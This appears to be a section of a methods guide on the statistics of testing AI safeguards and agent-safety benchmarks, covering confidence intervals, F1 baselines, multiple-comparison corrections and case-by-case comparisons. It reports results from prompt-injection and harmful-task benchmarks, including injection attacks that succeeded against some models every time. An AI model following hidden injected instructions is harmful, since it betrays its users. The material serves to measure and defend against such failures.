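### When outside benchmarks disagree

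Anyone testing on somebody else's benchmark has to choose which one to use. For their survey, Li and colleagues ran 12 language models on four agent-safety benchmarks and compared the rankings. They used Kendall's W, which is 1 if all the rankings are identical and averages 0.25 for four unrelated rankings. They got 0.10, so the rankings showed no sign of agreement.

Some models' safety rankings reverse sharply from one benchmark to another. In AgentHarm, which tests whether agents will carry out harmful tasks, Grok 4.20 was by far the least safe model, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were among the safest. In AgentDojo, which tests whether agents follow malicious instructions hidden in the material they read, Grok was the safest, while the attacks on GPT-5.4 and Claude succeeded every time.

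These two benchmarks unsurprisingly disagree, since a model can refuse harmful requests and still fall for hidden instructions. It is stranger that GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed every test in AgentDojo and none in InjecAgent, which also tests hidden instructions. Li and colleagues treat the AgentDojo result as a real weakness because it was consistent across different simulated workplaces. But with such opposite results on the same risk, the set-up must matter a great deal. InjecAgent also contributed little to the comparison of rankings, because ten of the 12 models scored zero.

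In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) examined whether such scores can replace one another. They ran three benchmarks on the same 18 models, and the rankings again differed. Llama-3.1-8B, a small and fairly weak model, ranked safest on AgentHarm. AgentHarm scores how much of a harmful task the agent completes and doesn't count refusals separately, so an agent can look safe because it is incompetent.

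Wang and colleagues stress that disagreement between the benchmarks doesn't make any of them invalid, because they measure different behaviour. Two tests with a similar target did agree. Models that completed less of AgentHarm's harmful tasks were also better at resisting a separate set of jailbreaks, with a rank correlation of 0.72 after adjusting for the models' general knowledge. That estimate is very uncertain, with a range of 0.17 to 0.97, because it comes from only 19 models.

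A benchmark can also reward something other than good judgment. R-Judge, the third benchmark in the comparison, is the closest to a safeguard test: a model reads records of an agent's actions and decides whether each is safe. Its main measure is F1 for the "unsafe" label. If a share π of the records is unsafe, a model that always answers "unsafe" has a recall of 1 and a precision of π, so

F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

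In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a model that labelled every record unsafe would get an F1 score of 0.69. Five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues tested scored lower than that, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. The model o3-mini recognised 97% of the safe records but scored only 0.70 because it missed many unsafe ones.

The same formula shows why F1 scores from different benchmarks aren't comparable. A guard that always answers "unsafe" would score about 0.13 on ToxicChat, one of the datasets Artificial Analysis used, where roughly 7% of the prompts are toxic, but 0.96 on Young's new prompts. An author who reports F1 on an outside benchmark should also report the score that a guard that flags everything would get.

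These two studies mostly tested language models acting as agents, so they don't show how often benchmarks disagree about safeguards. But *ToolSafe* and similar papers attach their guard to an agent and use some of the same benchmarks. A safeguard's author who tries four outside benchmarks and reports only the best result has the same freedom to choose a favorable test as one who designs her own. She can limit that freedom by naming the benchmark before the first run, explaining why it fits the safeguard's purpose, and reporting the results of every benchmark she tries.

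Comparisons of a few systems deserve particular caution, and many safeguard papers compare no more than seven methods. Wang and colleagues found that, among their first seven models, those better at recognising safe records in R-Judge tended to do worse on AgentHarm, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter showed a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

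A finding deserves more trust when people with different interests reach it using tests built in different ways. CeSIA's researchers found that general-purpose models with a short prompt beat specialised products. Liao and colleagues, who had a guard of their own to promote, found that three general-purpose models beat all the existing guard models on their benchmark. One of the three, Claude Sonnet 5, had an advantage because it had also produced the labels, but the other two had not. Yang's follow-up paper found that language-model judges did much better than Yang's own rules. Each test has flaws that could explain its result, but the flaws are different.

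## Reporting results for small categories

Someone who plans to let an agent change system settings will care more about a safeguard's score on system settings than about its overall score. Benchmark authors therefore often report a score for each category, even if a category has only a few dozen cases. For the first AgentTrust benchmark, Yang reports 100% on one category of 50 cases, 98% on three and 96% on two. The best and worst scores differ by two cases, which could easily be chance.

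Few authors say how uncertain such scores are. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers from 2018 to 2024 that introduced benchmarks for language models. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Practice may have improved since then, and most of these benchmarks don't test safeguards. But the AgentTrust paper also gives no confidence intervals for its category scores, though it gives one for the computing cost its cache saves.

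The six slice scores also don't match the published total. They add up to 293 correct verdicts (97.7%), but the paper's overall score is 291 (97.0%). Version 0.3.1 of the rules scored 97.7%, and the slice scores for a second measure, the level of risk, also average out to that version's total. Yang may have copied the slice figures from an older run.

### Why the usual interval fails

Most published error bars use the normal interval,

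score ± 1.96 × √(score × (1 − score) / n)

where n is the number of cases. For 48 right out of 50, it runs from 90.6% to an impossible 101.4%. For 50 out of 50 it has no width at all, as if 50 cases had proved the safeguard perfect. The formula estimates chance variation from the errors in the sample, so it breaks down when there are none.

The Wilson interval avoids this. It contains every true accuracy that would put the observed score within 1.96 standard errors, and it calculates the standard error from that true accuracy instead of from the score. With z = 1.96, its limits are

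(score + z²/2n ± z × √(score × (1 − score)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

If every case passes, the lower limit is simply n / (n + 3.84).

The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact probabilities. Its lower limit is the accuracy at which a safeguard would have a 2.5% chance of scoring this well or better, and its upper limit is the accuracy at which it would have a 2.5% chance of scoring this badly or worse. The interval contains the true accuracy at least 95% of the time, whatever that accuracy is. Because of this guarantee, it tends to be wider than necessary.

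The Beta–Bernoulli interval is Bayesian. The author starts by treating every accuracy from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After s right verdicts and f wrong ones, the updated probabilities follow a Beta(1 + s, 1 + f) distribution, and the interval is the middle 95% of that distribution.

The table applies all four intervals to AgentTrust's slices and to its batch of 30 disguised commands.

| Result | Normal | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson | Beta–Bernoulli |
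|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of 50 | 100–100% | 92.9–100% | 92.9–100% | 93.0–100% |
| 49 of 50 | 94.1–101.9% | 89.5–99.6% | 89.4–99.9% | 89.6–99.5% |
| 48 of 50 | 90.6–101.4% | 86.5–98.9% | 86.3–99.5% | 86.5–98.8% |
| 30 of 30 | 100–100% | 88.6–100% | 88.4–100% | 88.8–99.9% |

The last three columns hardly differ, so the choice among them matters much less than avoiding the normal interval.

Statisticians judge an interval by its coverage, the share of repeated tests in which it contains the true value. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) measured coverage on 80,000 artificial test results with 3 to 100 cases each. Even with 100 cases, 95% normal intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The Wilson and Beta–Bernoulli intervals stayed close to their targets in small samples too.

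The 2.5-point shortfall understates the problem for most safeguards, because Bowyer and colleagues spread the true accuracies evenly between 0 and 100%, and the normal interval does worst near the ends of that range, where most safeguards score. For a safeguard with a true accuracy of 97% and a slice of 50 cases, coverage is about 78% for the normal interval, 94% for Wilson and Beta–Bernoulli, and 98% for Clopper–Pearson. Nearly all of the normal interval's failures occur in tests where the safeguard makes no errors.

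Arawjo (2026) makes a similar recommendation in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, which introduces evalstats, a free program that chooses statistical methods for small AI evaluations. Based on simulations with artificial data and samples from real benchmarks, Arawjo recommends the Wilson interval for a single pass rate on 15 to 100 cases. Arawjo also warns against bootstrap intervals, which are computed by redrawing the tested cases at random thousands of times. If all 50 cases passed, every redrawn sample also has a 100% pass rate, so the bootstrap interval has no width either.

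Bowyer and colleagues deliberately avoid naming a sample size at which the normal interval becomes reliable. For an accurate safeguard, the number of errors is a better guide to its reliability than the number of cases. Yang's second set, with 29 errors in 630 cases, gives an interval of 93.8–97.0% by the normal formula and 93.5–96.8% by Wilson's, so either formula is adequate there.

None of these formulas works for F1, which combines two rates and isn't a share of cases. Bowyer and colleagues suggest treating the four underlying counts (attacks caught, attacks missed, false alarms and harmless cases allowed) as the data. The benchmark's author then draws many plausible sets of true rates given those counts, calculates F1 for each set and reports the range containing the middle 95% of the F1 values.

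### Misses need their own denominator

Of the 50 cases in AgentTrust's system-configuration slice, 20 should be blocked, 8 call for a warning and 22 are harmless. A safeguard can miss an attack only in the 20 that should be blocked, so a score of 50 out of 50, with an interval starting at 93%, does not show that at most 7% of attacks get through.

If a safeguard with a true miss rate of q is tested on 20 independent attacks, the chance that it misses none is (1 − q)²⁰. This chance falls to 5% when q is 13.9%, so a result of no misses is compatible with a safeguard that misses about one attack in seven. The 13.9% limit is one-sided, with all of the 5% risk of error on the upper side, because the miss rate can't be below zero. A two-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson interval would run from 0 to 16.8%.

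Under a shortcut known as the rule of three, a safeguard that misses none of n attacks has a miss rate below about 3/n with 95% confidence. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. For 20 cases, the rule gives 15%, slightly above the exact figure. To claim a miss rate below 1%, an author needs about 300 attacks without a miss, more than twice as many as in all six AgentTrust slices.

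With one miss, the 3 becomes roughly 4.7, and with two it becomes roughly 6.3. These approximations work best with at least about 50 cases. For one miss in 20 cases, the exact limit is 21.6%.

The same calculation applies to false positives. If the safeguard allows all 22 harmless cases, up to 12.7% of harmless actions of this kind could still set it off. The batch of 30 disguised commands, on which the safeguard got a perfect score, contains 19 cases that should be blocked, 8 harmless ones and 3 that call for a warning. The upper limits on the error rates for these groups are 14.6%, 31% and 63%, so the 3 warning cases provide almost no evidence of how well the safeguard handles warnings.

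### A perfect slice among six

An author with six slices may be tempted to write that her safeguard is flawless on one kind of danger and weakest on another. Suppose it is equally good at all six, with a true accuracy of 97%. Each slice of 50 cases then has a 22% chance of a perfect score. The chance that at least one of the six is perfect is

1 − (1 − 0.218)⁶ ≈ 77%

There is also a 32% chance that at least one slice scores 92% or less, so an author could easily report a strength and a weakness that are only due to chance.

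AgentTrust's six slices of 50 contain seven errors in total. If those errors fell at random, there would be a 94% chance that at least one slice had none. The perfect score for system configuration is therefore no evidence that the rules handle this category better than the rest. The six scores vary less than they usually would by chance alone.

An author who wants to claim differences in several slices has to correct for the number of tests. Suppose she compares her safeguard with a competitor on six slices. For each slice, she calculates a p-value, the chance of a difference at least as large as the one she observed if the two were equally accurate. To apply the Holm correction, she sorts the six p-values from smallest to largest. The smallest has to be below 0.05/6, the next below 0.05/5, and so on. She stops at the first one that fails and claims differences only in the slices before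 it.

| Slice, by p-value | p-value | Holm threshold | Can she claim a difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.004 | 0.0083 | Yes |
| Second | 0.009 | 0.0100 | Yes |
| Third | 0.020 | 0.0125 | No, and she stops here |
| Fourth | 0.030 | – | No |
| Fifth | 0.200 | – | No |
| Sixth | 0.600 | – | No |

Without the correction, she would have claimed four differences. The simpler Bonferroni correction, which uses the first threshold for every slice, would have allowed only one. Both methods keep the chance of any false claim at 5% or less, so Holm is the better choice.

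Intervals need a similar adjustment if a reader will scan all six and pick out the extremes. For 95% confidence that all six contain the true values, each has to be a 99.15% interval. The Wilson interval for a category with a perfect score on 50 cases would then start at 88% instead of 93%.

The number of comparisons grows quickly when a paper compares several safeguards with one another. Arawjo recommends two more efficient methods for this situation, Shaffer's and Romano–Wolf's, but Romano–Wolf's only with at least 30 cases. No correction works if the author leaves out slices she examined but chose not to report, or defines the categories after seeing where the errors are.

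### Two safeguards on the same cases

If two safeguards run on the same cases, the author should compare their results case by case. Suppose safeguard A gets 48 of 50 cases right and safeguard B gets 43. Cases that both get right or both get wrong don't help determine which is better, so McNemar's test uses only the cases that exactly one safeguard gets right. If the two are equally accurate, each of these cases is equally likely to favour A or B.

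The totals of 48 and 43 are compatible with several splits. The table gives the p-value for each, using the mid-p version of the test that Arawjo recommends. This version counts only half the probability of the exact split that occurred, because the ordinary version is too cautious in small samples. The last column gives an interval for A's lead by Bonett and Price's method, which uses the normal formula after adding one case to each kind of disagreement and two to the total.

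| Only A right | Only B right | p-value | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0.03 | 0 to 19 points |
| 6 | 1 | 0.07 | −1 to 21 points |
| 7 | 2 | 0.11 | −3 to 22 points |

If a paper prints only the two accuracies, readers can't tell these situations apart. The author should report the two disagreement counts or publish every verdict. Yang's scripts save each method's result on every case, so anyone who runs them can compare AgentTrust with its competitors in this way.

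Statisticians disagree about the best interval for paired results. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method, but in Arawjo's simulations, Bonett and Price's interval did better in the worst cases and was much faster to calculate. An author who has the disagreement counts can use either one, and readers can check the result.

A five-point lead would be even harder to establish. With 50 cases, it is a net difference of two or three cases, which no statistical test is likely to distinguish from chance.

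### Borrowing from the other categories

If the categories are similar, the results for the other five contain some information about the sixth. Partial pooling uses this information by moving each category's score towards the overall score. In a simple version,

pooled estimate = (n × category score + k × overall score) / (n + k)

where n is the number of cases in the category. The number k expresses how alike the categories are. If k is 40, the overall score counts as much as 40 extra cases. The analyst normally estimates k from how much the category scores vary.

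Pooling keeps readers from taking high or low scores that are due to chance too seriously. On average, pooled estimates are closer to the truth than raw scores. But a deployer may care less about the average than about whether one category is bad, and pooling can hide a bad category.

Suppose the overall score is 95%, k is 40, and the safeguard gets only 7 of 10 cases right in a category for database commands. The pooled estimate is

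(10 × 70% + 40 × 95%) / 50 = 90%

The estimated error rate has dropped from 30% to 10% because the safeguard does well on other dangers. If the category had 50 cases and the same 30% error rate, the pooled estimate would be about 19%. Pooling therefore hides a weakness most in the categories with the fewest cases. It is also harder to justify if the safeguard has many rules for five of the categories and none for the sixth, because the categories are then not alike in the way the method assumes.

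An author who pools categories should report the raw counts beside the pooled estimates. She should not pool a category with the others if she had reason, before seeing the results, to expect it to differ.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes a more sophisticated approach in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). It uses generalized linear mixed models, which estimate the difficulty of each question and the ability of each system. An analyst can add a term for each category, and the statistical model then pools results across categories to a degree that depends on the data. NIST illustrates the method with 22 language models on three benchmarks and reports that it often measures uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

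According to the trade publication ExecutiveGov, NIST warns that accuracy on a benchmark may differ from generalized accuracy, which is accuracy across the wider population of questions the benchmark represents, and that the two may require separate calculations. For example, a fixed set of rules gives the same verdict on a case every time, so its accuracy on the 50 tested cases is known exactly. An interval is useful only for estimating its accuracy on other cases.

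A mixed model won't make results from a very small benchmark reliable, though. With six categories and seven errors, the data contain little information about how much the categories really differ, so the model's assumptions largely determine its estimates.

### Fifty cases from ten templates

All the intervals so far assume that the cases are independent, but variants of one template tend to pass or fail together. For 50 cases written from ten templates, five from each, a standard formula gives the effective sample size, the number of unrelated cases that would contain as much information:

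n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of cases per template and ρ is the correlation between the results of two cases from the same template. If ρ is 0, the cases are independent and the effective size is 50. If ρ is 1, the five versions always pass or fail together and the effective size is 10. If ρ is 0.5, the effective size is 50/3, or about 17.

Using 17 instead of 50 in the Wilson formula gives an approximate interval. For a perfect score, the interval widens from 93–100% to 81–100%. For a score of 96%, it is 75–99%. The effect on the miss rate is larger. If the 20 cases that should be blocked come from four templates, their effective number is less than 7. Zero misses would then be compatible with a true miss rate of up to 36%, compared with 14% for 20 unrelated cases.

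The author has to estimate ρ, but she can't do so from a perfect slice, because there are no failures to show whether they occur together. Clustered standard errors, a common correction for grouped cases, have the same weakness as the normal interval, because they are zero if every case passes. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, they also gave intervals that were too narrow in small samples, and only a Bayesian model that allowed accuracy to vary between groups had the right coverage. An author who doesn't want to fit such a model can try several values of ρ, or cautiously count each template as one case.

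Repeated runs of the same cases aren't independent either. They show how consistent a screening prompt is. *SafeLLM4SE* (Ortin, 2026), a reporting standard for software tools based on language models, treats this consistency as separate from the uncertainty of the estimate. An author should report both if her safeguard can give different answers to the same case.

### Errors that no interval includes

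A confidence interval accounts only for the uncertainty from a limited number of cases, so it doesn't correct for patching. If frozen rules get 35 of 50 cases right, the Wilson interval is 56–81%. After the author patches all 15 failures, the same formula gives 93–100%, even if the patches barely help with new cases. A patched slice of 500 cases would give an even narrower interval, but the score would be just as unreliable.

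The intervals for AgentTrust's slices and its 30 disguised commands show only how uncertain the scores would be if the cases had never influenced the rules.

The interval also doesn't account for design bias. The formulas assume that the author drew the test cases at random from all the cases she wants to know about, which is rarely true of hand-written tests. Bean and colleagues found that only 17.1% of the benchmark papers they reviewed used random sampling for even part of their data.

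Wrong labels cause a third kind of error. Authors sometimes use a language model to decide whether a safeguard's answer was right, check the model against a small sample of human labels, and then calculate statistics as if all the model's labels were correct. Arawjo's simulations show that this can produce false findings even when the model agrees closely with people. For pass/fail judgments, higher agreement reduced this risk but did not remove it.

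Arawjo recommends prediction-powered inference, which uses a random sample of human-labelled cases to estimate the judge model's errors and correct the overall result. Evalstats requires at least 15 human labels and 50 cases judged by the model, so many categories are too small for this method. An author with 30 cases would do better to have people label all of them.

### Choosing slice sizes in advance

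Before writing any cases, authors can calculate how large a slice has to be. The table gives the approximate margin of error from the Wilson interval at two levels of accuracy. The last column gives the one-sided upper limit on the miss rate if a safeguard misses none of that many attacks.

| Cases | Margin if about 50% are right | Margin if about 95% are right | Highest miss rate after no misses |
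|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | ±20 points | ±11 points | 13.9% |
| 50 | ±13 points | ±7 points | 5.8% |
| 100 | ±10 points | ±5 points | 3.0% |
| 300 | ±6 points | ±3 points | 1.0% |

The first column of numbers gives the total number of cases for the two margins, but only the number of cases that should be blocked for the miss rate. If 40% of a slice's cases are attacks, the slice needs 250 total cases to support a 3% limit on the miss rate.

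Planning for a perfect result is risky. To show that the miss rate is below 5%, an author needs 59 attacks without a miss. A good safeguard that misses 2% of attacks has only a 30% chance of catching all 59. She should therefore collect more cases than the minimum and decide beforehand how many misses she can tolerate.

*CFAgentBench* (Srivastava, 2026), which tests agents that do the accounts of construction companies, gives a published example of such planning. Some of its tasks require the agent to wait for a person's approval before moving money, but it isn't a safeguard benchmark. The planned public test has 569 tasks, enough for an overall margin of 4.1 points. The smallest of its eight subject areas has 33 tasks and the largest has 140, which gives margins of about 16 and 8 points if half the answers are right. Srivastava considers only the three largest areas big enough for separate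 claims and wants to enlarge the others until every margin is below 10 points, which would take about 93 tasks in each.

These are targets for the finished benchmark. The first experiments used 40 tasks and had an overall margin of about 15 points, so Srivastava treats the ranking of the three tested models as within the noise. Two areas had one task each. Srivastava lists their results but calls them no better as evidence than a coin flip.

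Srivastava is less cautious about billing, where two models succeeded in about 90% of attempts and a third in 37%. The paper calls this difference robust because it is larger than the intervals. But there were only six billing tasks, and the Wilson intervals for 90% and 37% of six overlap, running from about 50% to 99% and from 11% to 73%. The tasks were also versions of one job, drafting a payment application for different building projects. Billing was one of eight areas, and a difference this large was more likely to appear in at least one of the eight than in a single area chosen beforehand. The published intervals don't support the claim that the difference is robust, though it may well be real and a case-by-case comparison might support it.

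If an author can't collect enough cases, she can merge slices. This makes sense when the dangers are similar and a deployer would respond to them in the same way, for example by adding the same human approval step. AgentTrust's six slices have between 20 and 24 attacks each, too few to estimate the miss rate for any one category precisely. Together they have 129 attacks. Yang's main result missed seven of them, a rate of 5.4% with a Wilson interval of 2.7–10.8%. The merged figure is useful to someone who expects a similar mix of dangers, but not to someone whose agent only manages system settings.

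The author should decide whether to merge categories before she sees the results, and she should still publish the counts for each one. Otherwise she could hide a weak category by combining it with a strong one. Categories with different policies shouldn't be merged at all, since a single rate covering both reading customer records and deleting files would have no clear meaning.

For very small slices, counts alone are better than percentages. Evalstats reports no statistics for fewer than 15 cases, a limit that Arawjo describes as only loosely based on the simulations. The Wilson formula still works below that limit, but the interval is too wide to be much use: for 8 out of 8, it is 68–100%. Readers can see how little evidence there is from "8 of 8", and are less likely to compare the slice with much larger ones than if they read "100%". The limit should apply to the denominator of each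 statistic, so a slice of 50 with 8 warning cases can have an interval for accuracy but should have only a count for warnings.

### A record for one slice

Official guidance is starting to cover benchmark statistics. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until 31 March 2026 on NIST AI 800-2, a draft set of practices for testing language models. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points out that the practices are voluntary. According to Arawjo, NIST and the Canadian AI Safety Institute ask evaluators for confidence intervals in their proposed guidelines, but such requests often don't specify a method for small samples.

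This effort only partly covers safeguards. In July, NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government bodies that test AI, published a best-practice document that excludes safeguard testing and the interpretation of results. Ortin's standard is more specific about the statistics, requiring an interval for every main result and recommending Wilson's for pass/fail outcomes. But it was written for software engineering and doesn't require researchers to report which cases prompted a patch.

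An author can meet these requirements with one short table per slice. The invented example below covers 50 cases about database commands.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Category chosen in advance? | Yes, one of six named before the first run |
| Cases by label | 22 allow, 8 warn, 20 block |
| Distinct templates | 25, with two cases each |
| Exposed cases at the first run | 0 |
| Pre-patch score | 44 of 50 (88%); Wilson interval 76–94% |
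| The same, allowing for templates (ρ = 0.5) | Effective size 33; interval 73–95% |
| Attacks missed before patching | 3 of 20 (15%); interval 5–36% |
| Harmless cases flagged or blocked before patching | 1 of 22 (5%); interval 1–22% |
| Wrong verdicts on warning cases before patching | 2 of 8 |
| Exposed cases at the second run | 50, because the author reran them all after each patch |
| Post-patch score | 49 of 50; no interval |

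Most of these entries come straight from the exposure log and the file of verdicts. The intervals for the two error rates don't account for the templates, so they should be somewhat wider too.

The post-patch score shows that the patches repaired five known failures. A confidence interval for the patched rules' miss rate would require fresh cases, and another 50 cases with 20 attacks among them would again leave that rate uncertain by more than ten percentage points.
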